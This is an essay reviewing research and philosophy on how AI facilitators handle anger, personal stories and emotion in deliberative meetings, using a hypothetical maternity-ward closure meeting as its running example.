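*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, suggested ways to reword people's messages. In October 2022, 1,574 Americans chatted in pairs with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three rewordings of certain messages before they were sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could reasonably see things differently, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit one, or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

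The partners benefited most. Those whose conversations included at least one suggestion rated the conversation about four percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. Their willingness to respect their opponents in general also rose by 2.5 points, or about six if the conversation ran its full length. The writers didn't rate the conversation any better, though they too became more respectful. The suggestions didn't change anyone's views on guns. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect.

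Reassuringly, the rewording didn't steer people's opinions, but we can learn little about anger from the experiment because GPT-3 offered its suggestions on a fixed schedule, whatever the tone of the message. To check that the rewording hadn't changed what people talked about, the researchers sorted messages into topics such as background checks and school safety. This kind of check can miss a lost accusation. If "They left us without a midwife and nobody will admit it" became "I'm concerned about midwife cover", the topic would still be staffing, but the accusation would be gone.

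*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat app that stops a message an LLM considers aggressive before the writer's partner can see it. Couples argued for 16 minutes at a time about real disagreements of medium intensity. They did this without help, with a bare reminder, with a neutral suggestion for rewording, and with a warmer suggestion that included emojis. The 31 people in the analysis reported communicating better with either kind of suggestion than without help. The reminder made no significant difference.

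Many participants said the interruption gave them time to cool off. The weak result for the reminder suggests an interruption isn't enough, and that people also need help finding other words. However, these are self-reports from people who knew what the app was for. In the couples' real quarrels over the next four weeks, some participants had no patience for the longer suggestions, and a shorter neutral one worked better for them. One participant enjoyed collecting the thumbs-up that the warm version gave for gentle messages. This may be harmless between partners, but a facilitator that did it in a meeting would be judging residents on how politely they spoke.

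Another participant worried that detailed suggestions would make couples "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality". *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It found that LLM rewrites moved people's emails towards the same formal and empathetic tone, and that the emails furthest from that tone changed the most. A facilitator that rewrote messages this way would change the angriest resident's words the most.

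It matters a great deal whether the writer can refuse the softened version of their message. *LLMediator* (2023), which describes a GPT-4 tool for settling disputes, considers sending that version straight to the other party, but warns that inaccuracies could cause misunderstandings and asks whether it is fair to put words in someone's mouth. Sending it directly seems hard to justify in a deliberation, because the other residents would respond to something the woman never wrote, and she might not understand why they seemed so unconcerned.

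### The case against calming

One argument for leaving anger alone goes like this:

1. Anger is sometimes apt.
2. Apt anger tells other people that somebody did wrong.
3. Calming the anger can therefore reduce the weight that a group gives to the complaint.
4. A neutral facilitator shouldn't reduce the weight of a complaint before the group has considered it.
5. So it shouldn't calm apt anger until the group has considered what the anger is about.

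The philosopher Amia Srinivasan is the best-known defender of the first premise. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), she argues that anger is apt only if it is about a real moral violation, the person knows about the violation, and the anger comes from that knowledge and is proportionate to the violation. If the authority could have staffed the ward that night and didn't bother, the woman's anger is probably apt. If a snowstorm kept the midwife at home, what happened may have been terrible luck rather than a moral violation.

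Srinivasan adds that answering apt anger by pointing to its bad effects can itself be a wrong. In one example, an unfaithful lover says that you shouldn't get angry because your anger will only lead to more cheating. Even if this is true, saying it doesn't answer your complaint, and it gives you another reason to be angry.

Martha Nussbaum thinks anger is never apt, because it always includes a wish for revenge. Srinivasan replies that someone whose friend has betrayed them may only want the friend to recognize the pain they caused. *Reframing Affective Injustice*, a reply to Srinivasan, accepts that anger can be natural, permissible and even useful, but finds it harder to call anger apt, partly because it so easily leads people astray. That risk is a good reason to check whether a particular person's anger fits the facts, but it doesn't obviously show that anger never fits them.

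The second premise depends on the difference between anger and disappointment. If I am disappointed that you betrayed me, I wish you hadn't, but if I am angry about it, I imply that you shouldn't have. An LLM that changes "I'm furious that there was no midwife" to "I was disappointed that there was no midwife" has changed the claim as well as the tone. Srinivasan also sees anger as a public act that calls on other people to join in condemning the wrong.

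A careful rewording could avoid this problem. For example, "The authority did wrong by leaving the ward without a midwife" is calm but still accuses the authority. Srinivasan would probably say that something is still missing, since she compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knows that a painting is beautiful but feels nothing has missed something, and so has someone who knows about an injustice and is unmoved. But this is a reason for the residents to feel angry as well, and a facilitator should not try to make them angry.

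The third premise is only sometimes true. In the mock-jury experiments, anger increased a man's influence but reduced a woman's, so a calmer message might have given her arguments more weight. *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn and Klinger, 2026) also found that harshness can backfire. People wrote to a bicycle repair shop about its offer, and a writing assistant advised them to sound either friendlier or more assertive. Others read the messages as if they ran the shop. When writers followed the advice to sound more assertive, readers' willingness to make concessions fell from 5.20 to 4.71 on a nine-point scale. Earlier negotiation research had mostly found that anger wins concessions. Both results may apply poorly to the ward, because a repair bill isn't a moral wrong.

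If anger does hurt her case, a well-meaning facilitator might advise her to soften it for her own good. Srinivasan places such advice in a tradition going back to the Stoics, and cites a 1965 debate in which the conservative William F. Buckley Jr. told the writer James Baldwin, in effect, that Black Americans' anger would only harm them. The advice can be correct and still be unfair, since anger often backfires only because of how others treat the angry person. Srinivasan calls it "affective injustice" when people must choose between responding aptly to an injustice and improving their own situation. In *Political Anger* (2022), the philosopher Myisha Cherry also points to the burdens hidden in advice to moderate anger. A facilitator can't remove the woman's choice between the two, but it can offer her help with wording without pressing her to take it, and remind the others to respond to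 her claim.

In the interview *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), Srinivasan argues that raising one's voice and grimacing are part of what anger is. She therefore rejects the distinction between anger and its expression, which a designer might use to argue that the facilitator calms only the woman's expression and leaves her free to feel whatever she likes. Nonviolent protesters can learn to be angry without showing it, but this takes a lot of training. Srinivasan's argument is stronger for a meeting in a hall than for a text chat, where people often write polite messages while fuming.

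One objection to the fourth premise is that anger can also give a complaint too much weight. If the residents are so shaken that they refuse to discuss money, calming the room might correct that. But a facilitator that decided her complaint was getting too much weight would be taking a side. So the argument seems to succeed as a default. It permits calming once the group has dealt with the complaint, or when there is a reason to calm people other than the anger itself.

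### Tone policing and tolerance for friction

Critics often describe requests for calm as tone policing, which means responding to how someone complains instead of to the complaint. The Wikipedia article *Tone policing* summarizes one scholar's charge that this treats the style of the complaint as the problem, rather than the injustice. If the facilitator asks the woman to start again more gently, the residents spend the next five minutes discussing her manners instead of the midwife. This is also an example of Young's worry about norms of calm speech.

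One common objection to the idea is that it is circular, because a person who tells others not to object to an angry tone is policing their reaction. Another is that it sets a double standard. *Tone policing and the assertion of authority* (Blog of the APA, 2022) includes an imagined sceptic who asks why some people's feelings are welcome while others' count as fragility. According to the post, this complaint has little merit because it confuses very different ways of intervening in a conversation. That seems right about many private arguments, but a neutral facilitator can't accept anger from only one side. If the man gets angry at being shouted at, the facilitator should ask what his anger is about too.

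The facilitator should also apply the same standard to polite hostility, because a resident's calm remark that some families always exaggerate can be crueller than swearing.

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, makes a different argument in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) describe deliberation as exercise for civic abilities that weaken without use, including the ability to share feelings, tolerate conflict and feel the weight of other people's experiences. Their example of a bad use of AI is an "F-bomb translator", which softens harsh language before it reaches the recipient. They accept that this might prevent escalation in volatile online forums, but think that in deliberation it may weaken the tolerance for friction that the process is supposed to build.

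This is plausible, but so far it is mostly an analogy. The evidence they cite on lost skills concerns maths and reading comprehension, where people did worse after ten minutes of AI help once they no longer had it. They leave measuring how the design of a process affects these civic abilities to future work. Some forms of help may even teach the skill. One of Chan and colleagues' participants hadn't realized how harsh certain phrases sounded and deliberately avoided them in later arguments. The objection therefore applies most clearly to silent rewording, since the writer doesn't learn to phrase things differently and the reader never has to hear the original wording.

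Chwalisz and colleagues would rather use AI to bring out friction. It could point out when a group nearing consensus hasn't answered a strong objection, or help people name the values behind their disagreement. At the ward meeting, the facilitator might say, "Most of you seem to favour closure, but nobody has answered the question about the midwife." This could well make the meeting more heated.

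### What anger does to everyone else

The best argument for calming anger is that it protects the people who aren't angry. Argyle and colleagues cite research that links divisive and uncivil talk online to people's withdrawal from politics. *Political rage and the value of valuing* describes a split among philosophers, some of whom stress that anger helps people notice wrongs, while others warn that it clouds judgement and damages relations between people who deliberate. The resident who has said nothing all evening may be staying quiet because of the shouting, in which case leaving the woman's anger alone helps her be heard but keeps that resident silent.

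Escalation can also ruin an agreement that was within reach. In one dispute that Hale and Gratch studied, which had a human mediator, the buyer had accepted the seller's offer of a full refund for the returned jersey. They then argued over an apology. The seller said they didn't negotiate with "customers like this", and the buyer walked away.

These are good reasons to deal with escalation, but they don't show that the facilitator has to make the angry person calmer. It could instead give the silent resident a private way to contribute, or make sure everyone gets a turn. In a survey that Hale and Gratch cite, most professional mediators said they promote the free expression of emotion. Hale and Gratch also quote two writers on mediation who call emotion "the pathway to discovering the values that are threatened". On this approach, a facilitator would let the woman finish before stating what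 she is angry about and adding her question about the midwife to the list for discussion. It could then suggest a break.

The order matters, but so does what happens after the break. If people express their anger and the group then returns to the agenda as planned, the group has let them vent without taking up what they said. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online, and one of those people found the conversation "cathartic". Relief may be a reasonable goal there, but the woman came to the meeting to change a decision, and feeling better is at most a bonus.

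### When calming is defensible

Threats are the easiest case, because the facilitator doesn't need to judge whether the anger is justified. If a resident says that anyone who votes for closure had better watch their windows, the facilitator should stop the discussion and alert the human organizers. Even justified anger doesn't give someone the right to frighten people into changing their votes.

An insult can come with a useful claim, as in "You idiot, those figures are two years old." In a text chat, the facilitator could hold the message back, tell the writer why, and suggest sending it without the first two words, which the group doesn't need. The facilitator should leave harsh words about the authority alone, because the residents are there to judge its decision. A person would also need to check automatic triggers, because the classifiers that Dorn and colleagues tested detected anger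 far too often in African American Vernacular English.

The reply to an insult matters too. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) tested different replies to people who had insulted someone on Reddit. Users who got a reply expressing appreciation posted fewer insults over the following week, and insults made up a smaller share of what they posted. Apologetic replies had the opposite effect. Neighbours in a meeting may react differently from strangers on Reddit, but the result is a reason not to assume that every reply meant to calm people will do so.

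Most objections to calming a participant's anger do not apply when she makes the request herself. If she asks for a break, or for help saying something less harshly, she has decided for herself how to present her anger. But if another participant asks the facilitator to calm her down, the facilitator should find out what he needs, which may only be the chance to finish a sentence.

The last case is anger that stops others from speaking. The facilitator should watch for that effect, however loud or quiet the anger is. If people try to speak and give up, or several go quiet after one person's outburst, the facilitator can ask them privately whether they have something to add. Focusing on the effect will sometimes lead it to step in against someone who isn't shouting. Cho and colleagues describe a doctoral exam in which a faculty member fired difficult questions at a student while the tension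 rose. A staff member eventually intervened, but only to announce that time was up. The student needed someone who understood the purpose of the exam and how much power the questioner had.

When anger does shut others out, the facilitator can set a rule about turns that applies to everybody. It might say, "Three people have tried to speak and couldn't, so let's take two minutes each." The woman also gets two minutes, and she can be as angry as she likes during her turn.

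## Inviting feelings and personal stories

A facilitator can also ask for feelings that nobody has expressed yet. One resident at the maternity-ward meeting has said nothing all evening, and a question about their experience might bring out something the group needs to know. The question might also embarrass them or sway the vote. Human facilitators have ways of inviting strong feelings without letting them dominate the discussion, and an AI can copy some of them. An AI can also easily make up a moving story when nobody in the room has one to tell, but inventing one is much harder to defend.

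### Why facilitators ask

People's feelings help a group understand what is at stake. The other residents can look up the distance to the next hospital in a table of travel times, but they learn what that distance can do to a family from the woman's account of her night on the road. Many people who would never make a formal argument can still describe what happened to them, which is why Sanders and Young wanted to make room for testimony.

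Personal stories may also help opponents get on with each other. Rajadesingan and Chebrolu (2026), in *Divisive or Bridging?*, analysed 400,000 political interactions on Reddit and found that comments with personal stories tended to be better received by people on the other side. People who tell stories may also be politer, which could explain part of this result. *Promoting Empathy, Connection, and Pro-Sociality Through Storytelling in American High Schools* (2026) reports that students who took part in a storytelling programme became less hostile towards people who disagreed with them about politics.

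*Hard to Say, Hard to Hear, Heart to Heart* (Stains and Sarrouf, 2022) describes a panel about polarization where Stains sat next to a young Black activist. The activist said he had become involved after someone shot and killed his father. Stains spoke next and talked about losing his mother when he was two. During the break, the young man came over and called him "brother from another mother". They had lived very different lives, but each recognized the other's grief. Stains and Sarrouf call this resonance, and doubt that any amount of policy discussion could have produced it.

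### How practitioners keep strong feelings within bounds

Stains and Sarrouf run dialogues between groups who have fallen out over religion, race or politics. They want "resonance, not wildfire", and one of their cases shows how wildfire can start. Eight like-minded people were preparing in a church basement to meet their opponents after lunch. One man, whom they call Henry, began to shake and weep because he had endured years of stereotypes from people like those in the other room. His allies tried to help by getting indignant on his behalf and insulting the other side, but he got worse as their voices rose.

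The facilitator, Gina, called a break and sat down beside Henry. She reminded him that the group's agreements included a right to pass, so he could skip the next session. She asked what he had hoped to achieve by coming, and when he had heard such remarks before without breaking down. Then she asked what she should do if he cried. "Move things along," he said. "Get me out of the spotlight." After the break she had the whole group practise saying what they felt in words their opponents might be able to take in. Henry went to the joint session, where everyone answered the same prepared questions in turn, with time to think first and a limit on each answer.

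Gina gave Henry control over whether he spoke and how long people looked at him, and she dealt with the allies who were making things worse, all without asking him to feel less. This is one success, told by advocates of the method, so it can't show how often the method works. But *Psychological Phenomena in Democratic Deliberation* offers other support for the general idea, summarizing research in which a discussion's procedures influenced which emotions people experienced at each stage.

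SNF Paideia's *Making Space for Emotion* (2026), a guide from a dialogue programme at the University of Pennsylvania, gives similar advice for classrooms. It says facilitators should tell people in advance what a session will cover and assume that somebody present has lived through it. They should invite people to share but not require it, and allow partial ways of opting out, such as writing instead of speaking. If one person becomes upset, they should offer everybody the chance to take a walk or sit back, so that the offer doesn't single anyone out.

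The guide also tells facilitators not to name people's reactions for them, and to say "I can see that this is generating some emotion" rather than "I can see you're upset". That seems right when a facilitator is guessing from tears or a raised voice, but it seems too cautious for the woman, who has said she is angry and might hear "some emotion" as avoiding her complaint.

An AI facilitator could take over much of this structure, including sending previews, keeping time, offering everyone the right to pass and collecting written answers. But it can't do everything Gina did. Stains and Sarrouf think the facilitator's human connection with participants is probably the most important factor, and SNF Paideia wants facilitators to let their own tears or anger show, which an AI could only fake. If a participant is likely to end up in Henry's state, a human facilitator should be there too.

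These methods also come from settings where nobody votes at the end. Stains and Sarrouf say their dialogues aren't policy-making exercises, though they can prepare people for one. A dialogue facilitator can therefore ask for a painful story without worrying much about whom it helps, but the facilitator at the ward meeting has to consider that because the meeting ends in a vote.

### Reflecting with a chatbot before the discussion

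An AI can also invite people to share feelings and personal stories privately, before the group meets. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT published in October 2026, reports an experiment that tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

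Before the discussion, people spent seven minutes either talking to a chatbot, writing answers to reflection questions by themselves, or watching an unrelated video. The questions covered what they thought and why, what they knew rather than assumed, and how someone who disagreed might reason. Each group then talked by text for ten minutes without any AI.

The chatbot was instructed to be non-directive, which meant helping people examine their views without pushing them towards any particular one. It could ask once for the main reason behind a view, but not keep asking for more. It could ask how a policy would work in practice, step by step. It could also mention one consideration on the other side, but not a string of objections, which might make people defensive. It had to reply in two or three sentences and avoid sounding like a therapist. It had an explicit rule against "emotional pressure".

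The researchers measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed in 2003 and based on Habermas's theory. An LLM scored each relevant message on seven things:

- whether it responded to other people;
- how completely it justified its position;
- whether it appealed to the common good or to a group's interests;
- its respect for the groups that the policy affects;
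- its respect for other people's proposals;
- its respect for counterarguments;
- whether it looked for common ground.

A group's score was the average of its messages' totals. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, and marks the statistically significant ones with an asterisk. The participants rated their own empathy and understanding just before the discussion.

| | Chatbot compared with video | Chatbot compared with writing alone | Writing alone compared with video |
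|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion | +0.31* | +0.27* | +0.05 |
| Empathy with people who disagree | +0.07 | +0.15* | −0.07 |
| Understanding of their reasons | +0.16* | +0.17* | 0.00 |

A difference of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median group in the video condition. Nearly all the gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38, against 0.04 in other groups), which are the groups that most need help. The empathy result is weaker, because chatbot users reported more empathy with dissenters than people who had written alone, but not clearly more than people who had watched a video.

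The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered anyone towards a side. More people changed their rating of the policy during the chatbot conversation (30%) than during the writing (23%) or the video (17%). But by the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far and in the same directions, so the chatbot apparently led people to do some of their rethinking earlier.

The index is a poor measure of whether a group has made room for personal experience. A message that supports its position only with an illustration gets one point out of three for justification, so the woman's story would score badly unless she added an argument. The paper compares two people who strongly opposed facial recognition. One, who had written alone, told the group, "In my town its local police stalking their wives and exes", and averaged 3.8. The other, who had used the chatbot, weighed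 catching criminals against possible misuse and averaged 7.4. The second person's messages are more balanced, but if the first person's claim is true, the group should want to hear a lot more about it.

High scores on this sort of index can also be misleading. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes all-AI groups whose conversations scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the index, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a real deliberative event. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, so they had little disagreement to work through. Flechtner concludes that such indexes measure how participants talk, but not whether they reason together.

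The experiment is good evidence that a neutral chatbot can prepare people for a disagreement, but it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot asks for painful memories, because this one asked only about reasons and assumptions. A facilitator for the ward meeting could use the same format and add a question about experience. It would then have to ask all twelve residents that question and tell them who would see their answers.

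### Speaking for people who aren't in the room

Some of the people with the most at stake never come to the meeting. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) had an AI speak for such people at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. The students had volunteered rather than being chosen by lot, and most already cared about the environment.

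In one session, the students split into four groups and drafted questions for a panel of experts. GPT-4o used a transcript of each conversation to generate three fictional people whose perspectives the students had overlooked. Each had a name, an income, political leanings and a life story, and at least one had to have little interest in sustainability. Once a group picked a character, the system wrote that person's objections, what they thought was missing, and a question for the panel.

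The students strongly agreed that this sparked discussion of missing perspectives. One said that Tony, an invented small-business owner, did care about climate change but "can't afford to care about it in that regard". Two of the questions that groups put forward, both about costs to small businesses, closely resembled ones the AI had written. But the students rejected most of the AI's questions, often because they were too general. Surveys before and after the first day also showed a rise in the students' empathy with people who disagreed with them. But they had talked to each other for much of that day, and there was no comparison group.

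One student warned that the tool could become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". This worry is serious because another common character was a member of the university's facilities staff, and somebody could have invited a real staff member instead. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they didn't ask any business owners or staff whether the characters represented them fairly.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large American school district that was redrawing its school zones. LLMs used 2,480 accounts by parents, students and staff to write first-person stories. Each story combined several people's experiences and linked to the original accounts. After people had reviewed and edited the drafts, the district published 124 of them.

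In a separate experiment with 198 parents from outside the district, stories full of concrete experiences earned more respect than stories full of opinions (3.72 against 3.29 on a five-point scale) and more trust (3.64 against 3.26), but they didn't change parents' positions any more than the opinion stories did. After the researchers revealed that an AI had written the stories, some parents were unconcerned, while others were upset or felt scammed. In the district, one person objected that "we've just created an avatar parent", but people mostly accepted the AI's role because there was so much material and humans had checked the results.

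The links to the originals were a weaker safeguard than they seemed. Team members checked 20 of the AI's stories and judged the citations correct only 55% of the time, and visitors opened a citation in just 12% of active visits to the published site.

### Does emotive language make a story stronger?

Adding emotional language to an AI's story may do very little to change listeners' attitudes. In *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?*, 321 college students listened to five AI-generated civic stories and afterwards felt more favourable towards people on the other side of politics. The researchers gave randomly selected students versions with extra descriptive and emotive language, but those students' attitudes changed no more than the others' did. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but the results show no sign of a large one.

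The stories' influence seemed to depend on whether students identified emotionally with the characters from the other side. Removing the emotive adjectives from an invented story would therefore probably leave most of its influence intact. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which an AI told to use moving stories was no more persuasive than one told simply to persuade.

*Designing an Adaptive Storytelling Platform to Promote Civic Education* (2025) describes a prototype that adapts stories to the listener, using facial emotion recognition to help keep students emotionally engaged. This may be reasonable in a lesson whose purpose everyone knows, but it would be alarming in a meeting that ends in a vote. The system would be selecting words for their emotional effect on participants, whether or not those words told them anything true about the decision.

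### Should an invented story count in a real decision?

Testimony is evidence because the speaker was there. If a woman describes ringing the ward, the other residents can ask her when she rang and check the staff rota for that night. If the AI facilitator invents a mother who lost her baby on the road under discussion, the residents have nothing to check, and the facilitator will make up her answers to their questions. The invented story is no evidence that the road is dangerous, but it may frighten residents as much as a true one would.

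One defence of imagined cases is that fiction teaches people things. An imagined case could make residents think about what a forty-minute drive to the hospital means to someone in labour. That seems true, but the case is then persuasive because of the length of the drive, which anybody can check. The facilitator could say, "Imagine making that drive in labour", without inventing a mother. It should also ask the residents to imagine living in a town that can't pay its bills.

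A better defence is that some people can't attend. The families who will need the ward in ten years don't know it yet, and leaving them out also distorts the deliberation. But an AI may represent them badly. Flechtner cites a comparison of 54 LLMs with real assembly members. In 19 of 24 cases, the LLMs' answers fitted the members' reasoning less well than people's own answers did. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents against a real deliberative poll and found that whether a simulation looks like a deliberation is separate from whether it matches the population. Newer models may do better at both.

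Even if an AI imitated people accurately, it would lack the authority to speak for them, because they did not choose it and cannot take back what it says. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accepts that invented characters can help people anticipate objections, but insists that those affected must be able to correct how an AI represents them. It calls such representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism".

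Labelling the story as invented is necessary, since people may otherwise feel cheated when they find out. But the label isn't enough, because people can still identify with characters they know are fictional, as they do when reading novels.

The most defensible rule seems to be that a facilitator may use an invented story to raise a question but not to help answer it. Tony was useful because he got students to ask what sustainability would cost small businesses. A facilitator can usually raise this kind of question without a character, by asking, "How would a family without a car reach the hospital, and how many families here don't have one?" If no question remains when the character is removed, the story was adding only feeling.

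Composite stories are harder to judge because every detail may be true. Suppose one family waited too long for an ambulance, another had no car, and a third faced icy roads. A composite narrator could suffer all three in one night. If each problem independently affects one birth in ten, all three affect only one in a thousand. The residents would be reacting to a disaster that no family described. Sharing three short accounts, each with its teller's permission, would be more honest, though less gripping.

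### What makes an invitation unfair

Real stories can also mislead a group if the facilitator asks for them unfairly, most obviously by asking only one side. Asking everyone the same question is a good start, but it may not be enough, because some harms are easier to tell as stories. A family can describe the night a birth went wrong, but a budget shortfall may harm hundreds of people slightly, leaving no single event to describe. The facilitator can help by asking how the last round of cuts affected particular people.

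Leading questions are unfair even when everyone is asked one. "How frightened were you?" assumes the person was afraid, so someone who was mostly furious or mostly fine has to contradict the facilitator before answering. Asking "What was that like?" avoids this because it doesn't suggest a particular feeling.

Pressing someone to relive harm wrongs that person, however it affects the vote. The woman has told her story once. If the facilitator asks her to take everyone back to the worst moment, she may feel that the group will take her complaint seriously only if she suffers in front of them. The other residents need to know whether there was a midwife, and they can learn this without hearing the details again. A right to pass also protects her less when eleven people see her use it.

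Bad timing is the easiest fault to hide. If a facilitator asks for the woman's story just before the vote, it will have more force than it would have had an hour earlier, and there will be no time for questions. The simplest protection is to set a time for personal accounts in the agenda, before anyone knows which way the group is leaning. A late invitation is sometimes still right, for instance when someone has been trying to speak all evening. The facilitator should then be willing to invite someone on the other side to speak too, and to delay the vote so that people can respond.

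The silent resident shows how these faults can combine. Suppose that seven residents seem ready to vote for closure, and the facilitator says in front of everyone:

> "You've been very quiet, and I can see this is painful for you. Before we vote, could you tell us how losing the ward would hurt your family?"

The facilitator has guessed at a feeling and announced it as a fact. It has asked for a story against closure at the moment when one would do the most to stop it, and the resident can't decline without seeming cold or ashamed. A fair version would go privately to all twelve residents, near the start:

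> "Is there anything from your own life that the group should know before it discusses the ward? It could be about births, money or something else. You can say it yourself, have me read it out without your name, or skip this question."

In a small town, the details of a story could identify its writer even without a name, so the facilitator should show the writer the exact text and get their agreement before reading it out.

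Suppose the resident writes that they had a terrible birth in that ward, that the staff ignored them for hours, and that they would be glad to see it close. They had kept quiet because everyone else's stories seemed to be about how much the town loved the ward. They would have had no good way to answer the first prompt, which asked how losing the ward would hurt their family.

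## Keeping emotion in summaries

Nobody from the health authority will be at the maternity-ward meeting. Its officials will read an AI summary, and if it leaves out what the residents felt, the officials will probably never know. LLM summaries tend to soften anger and sometimes omit the most painful events in a person's story. They also cover unusual opinions less well than common ones, although the studies that found this looked at viewpoints rather than emotion.

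### Five ways to get a feeling wrong

Suppose the woman tells the meeting:

> "I rang the ward and there was no midwife. We had to drive to the other hospital, and it went wrong on the road. I'm furious. Nobody from the authority has ever explained it to me, and I want them to explain it before they close anything."

A summarizer could distort her anger in at least five ways:

- Dropping it: "A resident described travelling to another hospital."
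- Softening it: "A resident was disappointed with staffing."
- Exaggerating it: "A resident was beside herself with rage."
- Detaching it from its cause: "A resident became angry during the discussion."
- Giving it to the whole group: "Residents are furious about the missing midwife."

The fourth sentence is true, so the distortion is easy to miss, but an official would probably read it as a remark about her temper. She may not object to the last sentence, because it helps her cause, but the other eleven residents might.

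### What happens to anger and grief

The most direct evidence on emotion in AI summaries comes from news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examines 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American political articles, collected from the summarizing tools in three web browsers. An LLM rated the anger in each article and summary as absent, moderate or strong. The tools toned down the anger in 56.1% of the angry articles and added anger to only 2.3% of the others. The results for fear were more mixed. The tools reduced it in 21.2% of the fearful articles and increased it in 11.7% of the rest.

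The tools' summaries were mostly accurate. On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, so a summary could lose the article's anger and still pass a fact-check. Microsoft Edge toned down 73% of the angry articles and Perplexity Comet 42%, which suggests that softening depends partly on a tool's design and not only on shortening the text.

Xia and colleagues count a less personal tone as better writing, and 72.7% of the articles with a personal tone got a less personal summary. Their standard is reasonable for news, since readers may want the facts without the reporter's feelings. But under it, removing the woman's fury from her testimony would also be an improvement.

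Life stories are closer to testimony than news is. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small LLMs summarize 154 interviews in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. They measured emotion by using word lists to score how positive, excited and powerful the language was in each interview and summary. The LLMs changed these scores by different amounts for different groups. For example, they made white men's stories more positive than some other groups' stories, and two of the three gave Black men's stories more language of strength and control.

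Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They repeatedly commented that the LLMs had omitted or glossed over weighty emotional events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and a summary of another mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. One woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, but the summary didn't mention it, possibly because safety training had taught the LLM to avoid the subject. In another case, an LLM overstated the emotion, turning a Black interviewee's description of growing up with few positive experiences of white people into "hatred for white people".

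Larger LLMs may do better, though Subbiah and colleagues doubt that size alone will fix the problem. Part of the problem may also be the instructions to focus on how each person finds meaning in life, which probably encouraged hopeful summaries. An authority that asked for "constructive themes" from the ward meeting could get the same result without meaning to hide anything.

LLMs can also add emotion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and LLM revisions of essays about self-driving cars. When people revised an essay, they typically changed the amount of language expressing any one emotion by less than 5%, while LLMs changed it much more and increased emotional language overall. A summarizer also has to choose new words, though summarizing a meeting is a different task from revising an essay. A text can gain emotional words and still lose the writer's emotion, as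 when "I'm furious" becomes "she shared her heartfelt concerns".

### The Habermas Machine

Some systems don't try to record what each person said. They write a single statement that the whole group can accept, which makes one person's anger especially hard to keep. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. It works like this:

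1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements, each of which tries to express the group's common ground.
3. A second LLM predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member.
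4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as if the members had held an election.
5. The members see the leading candidates, rank them for themselves, and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates and runs another simulated election. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of these and the earlier winner.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports that 5,734 people, all in the UK, took part in deliberation with an AI mediator. Each question takes about 15 minutes. Participants preferred the AI's statements to ones by human mediators, and rated them higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them more weight.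 However, people's own views were more likely to move towards the majority's position.

None of these results shows whether the statements kept anyone's feelings, and the voting step gives some reason to doubt that they did, because rankings record which statement a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose five residents use the machine and the two leading candidates are "We are angry that the ward had no midwife, and the authority must explain why" and "We all want safe births and good staffing." If two residents prefer the first and three prefer the second, the second wins, even if the two care a great deal and the three hardly care.

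An earlier DeepMind system combined scores for how much each person would agree with a statement. That method assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate, so there is good reason to use rankings instead. But with rankings, anger can disappear in the vote even when the LLM has written it into a candidate statement.

The woman could object to this in her critique, and the revised statement might then mention the midwife. It still couldn't truthfully include "we are angry" if she is the only angry person. A statement of common ground is the wrong place to record one person's feeling, so the authority would also need an account of what individuals said.

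### Agreement without meeting

Critics of the machine object that its participants never meet. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) calls the process "deliberation without citizens". Participants write to the machine and rank its responses, and nobody has to answer anyone else's argument. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds that the design overemphasizes agreement and confines each participant to a private space.

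In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra thinks disagreements and emotional responses help people understand each other's values, so a system that bypasses this friction removes much of what makes deliberation worthwhile. Sætra points out that the 2024 study measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or empathize with one another.

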